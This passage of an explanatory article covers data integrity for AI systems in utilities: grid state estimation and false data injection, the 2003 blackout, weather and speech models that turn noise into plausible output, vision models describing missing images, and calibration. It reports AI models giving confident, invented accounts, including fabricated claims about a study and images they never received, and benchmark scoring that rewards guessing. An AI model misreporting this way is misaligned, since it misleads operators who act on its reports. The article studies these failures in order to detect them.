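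Data platforms add another risk when a company exports its readings for analysis. Cognite, which sells such a platform, treats a missing status code as Good, according to its *Reference* page for status codes. This default is convenient because plenty of old data never had codes, but it also means that if an earlier program strips out a warning, the platform treats the flagged reading as Good. The platform also leaves values marked Bad out of its responses unless the user asks for them.

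Leaving out bad values is often safe, but it can make an average misleading. Suppose a river gauge reports every five minutes during a storm. It reads 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, then fails as the water rises, and the next nine readings are marked Bad. A program that averages only the values it receives gets 1.1 metres for the hour. Those values are good, but they cover only the first quarter of an hour, before the flood. To detect this, a downstream model would need the number of missing readings, which the average doesn't include.

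Timestamps can't fully replace status codes. Under the OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue*, the source timestamp of a bad or uncertain value gives the time when the source recognised the problem or the server last tried to recover. If an export keeps the value and timestamp but drops the status, an old reading can therefore have a recent timestamp.

Converting data into text can lose information, and sometimes adds information that wasn't in the data. In Klymenko's plain-language experiment, small language models explained verdicts that detectors had already reached, because the models did much worse when asked to name the cause themselves. Software rejected any explanation that named a different cause or used a number absent from the evidence. Klymenko then read 50 of the accepted explanations and found one in which the model reported a sensor issue, although the detectors' verdict was "undetermined".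 One example is too few to estimate a rate, but the same error could plausibly occur in a shift report, where it is awkward to write "we can't tell".

### How a grid checks its readings against one another

Operators of large power grids can check a device's readings against others instead of relying on the device's own markers, because the measurements overlap. The power entering a substation has to match the power leaving it, apart from small losses. State estimation software uses such relationships to find the condition of the whole grid that best fits all the readings.

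The "state" is the size and angle of the voltage at each bus, a point where lines and equipment connect. The angle is the voltage's timing relative to the voltage at a reference bus. The software can use these values to calculate the flow on every line. The results can also replace readings. The data model of Netbeheer Nederland, the Dutch grid operators' association, includes a marker for a value that the state estimator has replaced, so a value shown as a reading in a control room may have been calculated rather than measured.

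In its simplest form, the method works like a satellite receiver's check on its spare signals. The measurement model is

z = Hx + e

where z now holds the meter readings, x the voltages and e the measurement errors, and H describes the grid. Real AC grids need curved equations in place of H, and the software solves them by repeated approximation, but the logic is the same. The estimator picks the state x̂ that makes the readings fit as closely as possible, giving more weight to more accurate meters. What remains is the residual:

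r = z − Hx̂

As with the three pressure gauges, the software divides each residual by its meter's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. It raises an alarm if the total, J, is over a chi-squared threshold. With m readings and n unknowns, the test has m − n degrees of freedom.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) separates this test from the task of finding which reading is bad. For that, engineers commonly use the largest normalized residual:

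normalized residual of reading i = |rᵢ| / √Ωᵢᵢ

Here Ω = R − H(HᵀR⁻¹H)⁻¹Hᵀ gives the expected spread of the residuals, and R contains the squared standard deviations of the meters. The residuals must be normalized because the estimate follows some readings more closely than others, which keeps the residuals of those readings small even when the readings are wrong. If the largest normalized residual is over a threshold, the software removes that reading and estimates again. Jovicic and Hug point out that this method finds only one bad reading per round, which makes it slow on a large grid.

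A junction with three lines illustrates both tests. It takes in 100 units through one line and sends out 60 and 40 through the other two, and each line has a meter whose error has a standard deviation of 1 unit. The two outflows determine the inflow, so one of the three readings is redundant.

Now suppose the meter on the 40 line reads 55. The outflow readings add up to 115, which is 15 more than the inflow reading of 100. The best fit spreads this mismatch evenly across the three meters and gives 105 in, with 55 and 50 out. Each reading is off by 5 units, so J is 25 + 25 + 25 = 75. With healthy meters, J would exceed 10.8 only once in a thousand checks, so the software raises an alarm. But it can't identify the faulty meter, because all three normalized residuals are 8.7.

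A second meter on the same line, which correctly reads 40, settles the matter:

| Meter | Reading | Best fit | Residual | Normalized residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 100 | 103 | −3 | 4.7 |
| First outflow | 60 | 57 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Second outflow, faulty meter | 55 | 46 | 9 | 11.6 |
| Second outflow, extra meter | 40 | 46 | −6 | 7.7 |

The faulty meter now has the largest normalized residual. Jovicic and Hug also give a formula for correcting a bad reading instead of removing it, which subtracts Rᵢᵢrᵢ/Ωᵢᵢ from the reading. For the faulty meter, this term is 9/0.6 = 15, and subtracting it gives the correct value of 40.

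### False readings that agree

If the inflow reading in the three-meter example also changes to 115, it exactly balances the outflow readings of 60 and 55. All the residuals and J are then zero, so the test passes, even though the estimate is wrong by 15 units on two of the three lines. The test misses these errors because the readings match a physically possible set of flows.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids*, showed that power grids have the same problem. False readings that agree with one another and with the grid model can introduce arbitrary errors into certain state variables and still pass the existing tests. Liu and colleagues explain that this was surprising because engineers already had techniques for interacting bad measurements, including ones with non-random causes, and those techniques seemed at first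 to cover malicious data too.

The residual test has the same weakness in a power grid as in a satellite receiver. According to *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026), any change that fits the grid model leaves the residual unaffected, so a stricter threshold doesn't help. *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026) also notes that the test looks only for residuals that are too large, since bad data normally increase them. So readings that fit suspiciously well don't set off an alarm.

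The more complicated equations of a real AC grid do not make coherent false data impossible. Xiao and Weng (2026) found in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* that residual tests can fail there too when the altered readings remain consistent with AC power flow, and they called for defences beyond consistency checks.

One defence against false data is to use the grid's own history. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (Li, Qu et al., 2025) combines the usual estimate of the grid's state, based on a single moment, with a model of the grid's past behaviour. In simulations, this reduced the estimation error from targeted false data by over 70%. The method should work best when the false state is unusual for that grid, since one that resembles normal operation would presumably be harder to catch.

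Coherent errors can occur without an attacker, as with the gauges that shared a faulty reference. If a wrong scale factor makes every meter at the junction read 10% high, the readings are 110 in and 66 and 44 out, which still balance. The note "passed bad-data check" therefore gives an AI system good evidence that the readings are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are true.

### The August 2003 blackout

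A consistency check can also fail because the model of the grid is out of date, even when the readings are correct. This happened on 14 August 2003, hours before a blackout across parts of the United States and Canada. The blackout affected about 50 million people and cut off 61,800 megawatts of load, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Some parts of the United States had no power for two days.

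The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) coordinated reliability for several utilities, including FirstEnergy in northern Ohio. It normally ran its state estimator every five minutes. Another program then used the result to simulate the loss of individual lines and power plants and show operators what each loss would overload. At about 12:15, the estimator returned a solution with a mismatch outside the acceptable range. A power line in Indiana was out of service, but the estimator didn't receive that line's status automatically and still treated it as working.

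An analyst corrected the status and got a good solution by 13:00. He had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator automatically every five minutes so he could investigate the fault, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Nobody noticed until about 14:40. By then another line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and shut down. Its status wasn't automatically linked to the estimator either, so the estimator failed again.

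At 15:09, a MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer working on the problem that the Stuart–Atlanta line was in service. The engineer spent the next twenty minutes trying to fit correct flow readings to a model of the grid that still included the line. A phone call to a neighbouring grid operator established that it was out of service. The estimator then solved, and the simulation of further losses ran at 15:41.

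The estimator's output carried a warning during those hours, so in navigation terms it was unavailable, which is better than misleading. FirstEnergy's operators got no such warning when their alarm software stopped working shortly after 14:14, and they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and investigators found no sign that anybody noticed. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, an operator dismissed the information because his own system showed no such event.

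Between 15:05 and 15:42, FirstEnergy lost three major lines when they touched overgrown trees. MISO received the signal that breakers on the first line had opened, but its software didn't link the open breakers to the loss of a line. Its staff discovered what had happened when they reviewed the log that evening.

The state estimator didn't cause the blackout. The investigators also blamed poor tree trimming, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system and its operators' lack of awareness of what was happening. Losing the Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's area and mattered only because the line's outdated status disabled MISO's estimator. A working estimator would have let MISO assess the danger and issue warnings much earlier, though FirstEnergy's operators might not have believed them. By 15:46, the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500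 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. MISO's estimator was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade began.

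## How a model makes plausible output from noise

When MISO's state estimator failed in 2003, the failure was detectable because its solution came with a mismatch too large to accept. Many AI models give their users no such figure. When an input is bad, a model may pass the value through or replace it with a typical one. If a failed link to a pressure sensor reads zero, for example, passing the zero through produces a forecast of a burst main, while replacing it produces a forecast of an ordinary evening.

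When a model passes a bad value through, the error is often easier to notice, because nonsense input tends to produce nonsense output. When it replaces a strange reading with a plausible one, the output looks normal whether the reading was false or true. Replacement therefore hides a tank that is about to overflow as well as a broken sensor.

### A tank that reads 7 metres

Suppose a model tracks the water level in a tank. From the recent activity of the pumps it predicts 5.0 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its designer assumed that the level sensor has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The sensor then reads 7.0. A common method, the Kalman filter, moves the prediction part of the way towards the reading:

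K = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.2

estimate = 5.0 + K × (7.0 − 5.0) = 5.4 m

standard deviation of the estimate = 0.2 × √(1 − K) ≈ 0.18 m

K is the weight given to the reading, and it is small because the designer trusted the prediction more than the sensor. The last formula doesn't include the reading, so the stated uncertainty would be 0.18 for any reading. A reading of 70 metres would give an estimate of 18.0 metres, give or take 0.18.

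The operator sees 5.4 metres, which looks normal. If the sensor is broken and the water is still at 5.0 metres, the estimate is 0.4 metres too high. That may do no harm, but nobody learns that the sensor needs repair. If the water is at 7.0 metres, the estimate is 1.6 metres too low, which is nine of its own standard deviations. If the tank overflows at 7.2 metres, it would then have only 20 cm to spare, rather than the 1.8 metres an operator would calculate based on the displayed level.

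More readings don't quickly fix this. Suppose the sensor keeps reading 7.0, and the model treats each reading as new evidence about a constant level. After four readings, the estimate is 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.14, but it is wrong by a metre whether the sensor is broken or the tank is filling. After 36 readings, the estimate is 6.8. By then the model has either accepted a broken sensor's value or reported a real flood late.

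The information needed for a warning was available from the start. The reading was 2.0 metres from the prediction, and under the designer's assumptions that gap has a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres. A gap of about 4.5 standard deviations should occur less than once in 100,000 readings. A designer can set an alarm for gaps this large, as grid software does with residuals. The alarm wouldn't show whether the sensor or the tank was at fault, but someone could go and check. A neural network that turns readings directly into a finished answer often has no such gap to trigger an alarm.

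### Weather models started from noise

Weather forecasts matter to operators of power grids and reservoirs. AI models now beat conventional models on standard measures up to about 15 days ahead. Most learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European forecasting centre ECMWF. A typical model takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It can then use its own output as the next input and continue for months.

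In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each variable in the models' starting state. The noise was as large as the variable's normal variation. Aurora and SFNO removed it and went on to produce realistic weather. Pangu-Weather reduced it but settled into physically unrealistic patterns. The noise severely disturbed the forecasts from AIFS and GraphCast.

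The researchers then started the models from pure noise instead of real weather. Aurora and SFNO again produced realistic weather, while AIFS and GraphCast produced only unstructured noise. The researchers also replaced Aurora's surface and atmospheric data with a picture of a cat. Within about 50 steps, or twelve and a half days, Aurora had turned the cat into plausible weather that followed the seasons.

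The cat experiment is less alarming than it sounds, because anyone would notice a cat on the first day of a forecast. Starting the model from real data plus noise gave a more worrying result. The error, measured against a forecast from clean data, first fell as the model removed some of the noise, then rose within ten days as the two forecasts diverged. The maps looked cleaner while they were becoming less connected to the actual weather. Each noisy start also led to a new sequence rather than a copy of old weather, so a search of the archive wouldn't expose it.

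A wrong date can outweigh a complete and accurate description of the atmosphere. Lehmann and colleagues gave Aurora and AIFS the real atmosphere of 1 January, labelled 1 June. Within a few days, both forecasts shifted from January temperatures towards June ones, and the result looked plausible for summer. AIFS did this even though it passes noise through to its output. A single model can therefore either pass on a bad input or replace a good one with plausible false output, depending on which input is wrong.

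Some corruptions left visible traces. When the researchers scrambled Aurora's fixed maps of land, soil and terrain, its output stayed noisy, so a forecaster would see at once that something had gone wrong.

Lizerbram, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) studied a single storm in more detail in *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*. FourCastNetv2 uses the same basic design as SFNO. They added noise to all 73 of the model's variables, starting from the real state of the atmosphere on 13 September 2018, and ran 30 forecasts of 84 hours each for every level of noise. With noise of up to 10% of each variable's standard deviation, the predicted track stayed close to the hurricane's true path. From 20%, it drifted further away, though even at 50% the predicted storm generally moved in the right direction.

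FourCastNetv2 predicted a Hurricane Florence that was too weak and too short-lived at every noise level, including zero. Even without bad input, the model replaced the storm with something more typical, because a hurricane is itself unusual.

That test used noise with an average of zero. When the researchers added noise with a bias, the forecasts became nonsense within a few steps. They suspect the cause is the model's first stage, which rescales each variable using fixed averages. A shift in the data leaves the rescaled values off centre, and the error may then grow at every step. But the smallest bias they tried was 2% of a variable's mean. For air pressure at sea level, that is about 20 hectopascals, far more than a working barometer's error. The experiment therefore didn't test a small, realistic bias, which might pass through the model without any visible sign.

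Finally, they started the model from random numbers drawn from four different distributions. In every case, the map of sea-level pressure was smooth and coherent after 84 hours. But surface pressure kept much of its original randomness, and relative humidity high in the atmosphere included negative values, which are impossible.

### Robustness and the loss of warning

Lizerbram and colleagues present most of this as good news. By the definition they use, a robust model handles imperfect inputs gracefully and gives a stable prediction. Their case is strong for small errors, because real measurements are noisy and a hurricane forecast that changed sharply with every bad thermometer reading would be useless. They also point out that slightly altered starting conditions can be used to produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates how uncertain the outcome is.

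But the same definition counts a smooth forecast from random numbers as a success, which is hard to accept for anyone who has to act on the forecast. With 10% noise, the input still contains the hurricane's position, and the model recovers it. A random start contains no information about the real atmosphere, yet the pressure map looks equally good. Robustness is a strength while the input still determines the answer, but beyond that point it keeps users from noticing that the input is bad. For integrity, the nonsense that followed biased noise was a better failure because users could see that something was wrong.

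The researchers acknowledge part of this, writing that the model's smoothing may suppress finer features and misrepresent extreme weather. But one safeguard they suggest, forcing humidity back into the range from 0 to 100%, would make the output more physically plausible while erasing one of the few signs that the input was garbage. It would be better to raise an alarm before correcting the value.

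An ensemble could help detect random noise. Lehmann and colleagues ran Aurora from five different noise fields, and at the surface the five forecasts differed about as much as weather normally varies. Anyone who compared them would see that they didn't reflect the actual weather. An ensemble probably wouldn't catch the false date, because every member would have the same wrong date and shift towards June weather.

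Smooth output matters most when the true conditions are extreme. In Central Europe, ERA5 contains 273 unusually hot days between 2021 and 2024. Aurora, running freely from the start of 2021, produced 115, while SFNO produced 364. Of the 30 combinations of model, region and type of extreme, 21 had too few events. A free run over several years is much harder than a forecast for next week, but an operator who plans for heatwaves still shouldn't assume that a forecast without extremes came from data without them.

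### Speech recognition without speech

Speech recognition models can make the same mistake with words. Whisper, a free model from OpenAI, has an encoder that processes the sound and a decoder that writes text one piece at a time, based on the sound and on what it has already written. If the sound contains little evidence of speech, the decoder relies mostly on its knowledge of ordinary text, much as the tank's prediction outweighed its sensor. Because the decoder's main skill is producing text, it may write words for a recording of an engine, even though the correct transcript is empty.

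In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. It produced text for 40.3% of them. Two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of these outputs. The researchers attribute such phrases to training on video transcripts, and some outputs credited a subtitling community. When the researchers cut or extended the same sounds, the text often changed, so the sound alone did not determine the words.

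The figure of 40.3% depends heavily on the recordings and on what counts as text. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports 99.97% for the same version on 8,732 clips of city noise, where any output counted. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76.08% on those clips with Whisper's built-in filter for segments without speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found words in 61.9% of transcripts of room tone, and output in 100% of them if a lone full stop counts.

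A model's design also affects how often it turns noise into text. Wang and colleagues tested a different type of model, Conformer-CTC, which assigns each short slice of audio either a piece of text or a blank. It produced text for 13.52% of the city noise.

Newer systems have improved, but they still produce false transcripts. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper model, tested systems on 1,000 clips designed to trigger them. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of the clips, and Funasr for 29.3%. The researchers' own model did so for 4.5%. It has a small added network trained to predict the voice's pitch from the sound, and it uses that network's errors to measure how unreliable each moment of audio is. The decoder then gives less weight to unreliable moments. The model also had the lowest error rate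 on whispered speech, so reducing false text need not mean missing more real words. However, the researchers chose the test clips themselves, and results could differ with other noise.

### Fixes and what they cost

The simplest fix is to put a separate voice detector in front of the recogniser and send it only the parts that contain speech. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared this with their own method, which estimates the pattern of activity inside the decoder that accompanies invented text and subtracts it. They can apply the subtraction to all audio, or only where Whisper gives some probability that nobody is speaking. The table gives the average over three collections of sounds without speech, and the share of clear speech recordings that each system wrongly discarded.

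| Set-up for Whisper large-v3 | Text from audio without speech | Clear speech discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in filter only | 47.2% | 0.04% |
| Voice detector first | 5.2% | 0% |
| Subtraction where speech is doubtful | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Subtraction everywhere | 0.9% | 10.5% |

For an emergency line, the voice detector looks like the best of these, because a lost call is worse than a stray "thank you". However, Wang and colleagues cite a result in which one popular detector correctly handled only 61% of the clips in a collection of environmental sounds.

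Another approach is to delete known invented phrases afterwards. Barański and colleagues greatly reduced errors this way, using a list from their recordings. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a list from a much smaller collection, and the average fell only from 47.2% to 44.1%. This method misses invented phrases that aren't on the list, and it may delete a real "thank you".

Wang and colleagues reduced invented text by retraining part of the model itself. Each layer of the decoder has 20 attention heads, which select which earlier information to use, and they found that three of the 20 accounted for most of the invented text. They retrained those three on noise paired with empty transcripts. The share of city-noise recordings that produced text fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, and errors on clear speech rose only from 2.12% to 2.19% of words. When they retrained the whole decoder the same way,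 it produced almost no text from noise, but its error rate on real speech was 100%.

A model that never outputs text can score perfectly on a test that contains only noise. Zolkepli compared five versions of Whisper on both noise and speech and found that those that wrote less text for noise tended to miss more real speech. A version tuned for Malay wrote the least, producing words for 9.3% of non-speech sounds, against 89.9% for large-v3. But it recovered 41.1% of the phrases actually spoken, against 69.8% for large-v3, and returned nothing for 58% of clips with repeated speech, the kind of audio a caller produces by shouting "help, help, help".

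To reduce these errors, Zolkepli collected phrases that Whisper tends to invent and used other software to speak them aloud. The training data then included noise with empty transcripts and synthetic recordings of phrases such as "thank you for watching" with the words transcribed. Across 33 pairs of training runs, adding the synthetic phrases reduced invented words on real noise in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best version produced words for 2.4% of silent clips, down from 61.9%, and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases. It still produced words for 47.8% of difficult real-world recordings without speech, and its average accuracy across 58 languages fell.

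None of this would have prevented the error in Heber City, Utah, in December 2025, when an AI-written police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. In FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, a sergeant said the body camera had picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) gives the same cause. A local account in the AI Incident Database attributes the error to a Harry Potter film and also mentions a magic book that granted wishes, so the details are a little uncertain.

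A voice detector would not have filtered out the film's dialogue, because it is real speech. The software treated that speech as part of the incident. The police caught the mistake because the false passage described something impossible. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the passage might have described a gunshot or a confession, and an officer could easily have missed it. Police in Fort Collins, Colorado, had already found that a similar product, Draft One, worked poorly in the noisy downtown bar district (Fortune, 2024). Software that turns police radio into public crime alerts also has to work with bad audio, and it has produced false alerts.

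### Findings from images that never arrived

A model may describe an image even when it hasn't received one. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to leading models without any image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions testers commonly add, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old, so current rates may differ, though newer versions weren't reliably better in the study.

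If an upload fails between a camera and a model, the model can describe an image it never received, and the next program receives a report that looks ordinary. An automatic system may not detect the missing image, though a person who forgot to attach a photo would probably notice.

The invented findings were often alarming. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times in each of five medical fields, without giving it an image. Normal results and refusals were among the most frequent answers, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered them. A replacement value is therefore typical of the training data, which may differ greatly from the real world. The tank model replaced a high level with a normal one, whereas an image model that receives no scan may report a disease in a healthy patient.

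Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training permits this. Let Q be a question, V the image and A the answer. Training penalises a model according to how little probability it gives to the right answer. The best model that ignores the image has a larger average penalty than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

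where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that 99% of the inspection photos in a training set show no crack, and that each photo settles the matter. Ignoring the photos then costs only 0.08 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if cracks appeared in half of them. Training has little reason to prefer a model that looks.

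Ordinary training data also contain no examples with a missing image, so the penalty doesn't depend on what the model does when an image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues assume that the model then answers as if it had averaged over the images that usually accompany such a question. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, which would explain the diseases in the model's answers. The assumption fits what Asadi and colleagues observed.

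As a remedy, they added the missing cases by training models on each question four times, with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an image from another field. The correct response to the last three was to decline. The table shows how often one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered as if the image supported the question, averaged over four training runs.

| Image supplied | Before | After |
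|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| From another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the right kind | 37.5% | 24.4% |

As a side effect, the model refused to answer for about 14.8% of valid images, up from 2.6%. The refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25% between runs that differed only in their random starting point, so a buyer would have to test the particular copy. The rates of false answers are probably somewhat too high, because the software that judged the answers labelled more of them as mirages than human reviewers did.

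In a separate test, fine-tuning on good images alone raised the rate of false answers from 44.7% to 96.4%. When the training also included general examples of refusing questions that a valid image couldn't answer, the rate was still 77.3%. A utility that fine-tunes a model on its own inspection photos, all sharp and correctly labelled, could therefore end up with one that almost never reports that a photo is missing.

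Even with the right image attached, a model may answer from the question alone. The output doesn't reveal this, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) labels likely mirages by comparing a model's answers with and without the image. Asadi and colleagues suggest a similar check for systems in use. If removing the image barely changes the answers, the image isn't contributing much. The check works best for blank and missing inputs. A sharp drone photo of the wrong transformer is a harder case, because the model may use the photo fully and still describe the wrong equipment.

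## Why a model sounds certain when the evidence is weak

A model usually sounds as certain when it describes the wrong electrical transformer as when it describes the right one. A supervisor who reads "Zone 7 is stable" may take that tone as a sign of good evidence. But a model's "confidence" can mean a probability inside the model, a number it states, or the tone of its text, and these often don't match.

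### Internal probability, stated confidence and fluency

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text. Suppose that after "Zone 7 is" it gives "stable" a probability of 0.6, "steady" 0.3 and "leaking" 0.1. These probabilities are about wording, and "stable" and "steady" mean the same thing here, so the model gives a total probability of 0.9 to there being no leak, which is more than it gives either word. The supervisor normally doesn't see these numbers.

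Researchers can better estimate the probability that a statement is true by asking the model whether a finished answer is correct and measuring the probability it assigns to "yes". They still need to correct this measure, called P(True), against questions with known answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used uncorrected P(True) to choose which questions a set of small open models should answer. The scoring rule made an answer worthwhile only if it was more than 75% likely to be right, and the models scored worse than if they had answered nothing.

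A model generates a statement of confidence, such as "I am 95% sure", the same way it generates any other text, so the statement need not match the model's internal probability.

Fluent writing is a poor guide to accuracy. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns they can learn, whereas a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. A model can therefore write a flawless sentence containing a date it has no evidence for. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) describes this happening while he was preparing the paper with help from Anthropic's Fable 5. The model gave him accurate tables of his results and three invented claims about how his study worked, with no obvious difference in tone. He noticed only because the claims didn't fit the design he knew. This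 is a single case, but a shift supervisor might not know a system's design well enough to catch similar errors.

Training can also make a model's internal probabilities a less accurate measure of how often it is right. In an OpenAI chart reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training, in which it learned to predict text. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score highly. Moon found a similar effect in four families of open models. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour some answers over others, raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by about 9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

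### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts a model's statements into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in group b − share correct in group b|

Here n_b is the number of statements in group b and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 statements about pumps:

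| Stated confidence | Statements | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, so stated confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) applied this to 87 open conjectures in geometry. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra put its chance of solving each one at 61.7% on average, but it solved 10.3%. The ECE was 0.513. Part of that gap may come from selection, since the model picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favours the ones it overrated. Its ratings were still useful for ranking, as it solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and only 5 of the other 70.

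A model can also sound uncertain about almost everything. Moon tried to train one small model, OLMo 3 7B, to state better-calibrated confidence, and two of the three trained copies ended up stating 29% for almost every answer. Like pressure monitor B's constant 99%, such a number can be well calibrated without showing which answers to check. In the extreme case, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has an ECE of zero, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to their 2025 paper, points out.

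Recent models are fairly well calibrated on more ordinary tasks. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured an expected calibration error of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting, but 0.344 for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its human tester did better than any model. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), three newer Claude models had median errors between 0.066 and 0.075 when labelling texts.

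Sánchez's main experiment is closer to how a utility would use a document-search tool. Six leading models answered 41 questions about an invented set of financial records, three times each. In one condition they got only the documents they needed, and in the other they had to search the whole folder. The table covers answers from two of the models that were given with a stated confidence of 90% or more.

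| Model | Documents | Average stated confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Whole folder | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 | Relevant only | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | Whole folder | 93.5% | 88.9% |

With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol put all 123 of its answers in this top group, so its confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated under the same conditions, but adding the irrelevant documents lowered its accuracy by about 6 points and its confidence by only 1. Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers in the full folder had a stated confidence of 80% or more. That share is probably too high, because the grading software sometimes failed correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". A provisional rescoring lowered the share to about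 50%.

### Calibration on new data

A model that is calibrated on one set of data can be miscalibrated on another. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to normal pressure whenever the sensor reads 5.0 bar, and over the past year the pressure was normal in 90% of those cases. Then a hard frost jams sensors and bursts pipes, and the pressure is normal in only 60% of the cases where a sensor reads 5.0 bar. The model receives the same input and still outputs 90%, so its calibration gap grows from zero to 30 percentage points even though the model hasn't changed.

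Tests on familiar data can't show whether a model will be overconfident on unfamiliar data. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used one random half of a test set to choose a threshold for declining to answer, then tried that threshold on the other half. The share of questions declined was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. But random halves of a test set closely resemble each other, while conditions during a frost can be very different from those of the previous year.

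Moon tried a harder version with two collections of short factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA. He corrected the models' P(True) values using TriviaQA, then had software release only the PopQA answers with a corrected value above 75%. It released 29% of the PopQA answers, and the result scored worse than withholding everything. When he corrected the values using PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA, the correction was too cautious, which did less harm. A utility wouldn't know in advance which way its correction would err. It would need labelled examples from frosts, floods and sensor failures, which are the kind it has fewest of.

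### The incentive to guess

Why would a model answer at all when its evidence is weak? Kalai and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and Georgia Tech when they first made the argument, blame the way developers test models. Their 2025 argument has four premises:

1. Learning to predict text produces some false statements, even if every sentence in the training data is true.
2. Most popular benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know".
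3. Under that scoring, a guess has a higher expected score than "I don't know".
4. Developers select and tune models to do well on those benchmarks.

It follows that later training, which could teach models to admit uncertainty, tends to favour models that guess.

The first premise rests on a mathematical result about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is calibrated. It doesn't make errors inevitable in a finished product, because a program could answer from a fixed database and otherwise say "I don't know."

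For the second premise, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gave that answer partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing false statements.

The third premise is that guessing scores better than answering "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so even a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. The 2026 paper shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer 63.2% of the time. Accuracy ranks o4-mini higher, even though it was clearly worse for anyone who might act on the answers.

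The remedy is to charge for errors and to state the charge in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a chosen threshold between 0 and 1. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

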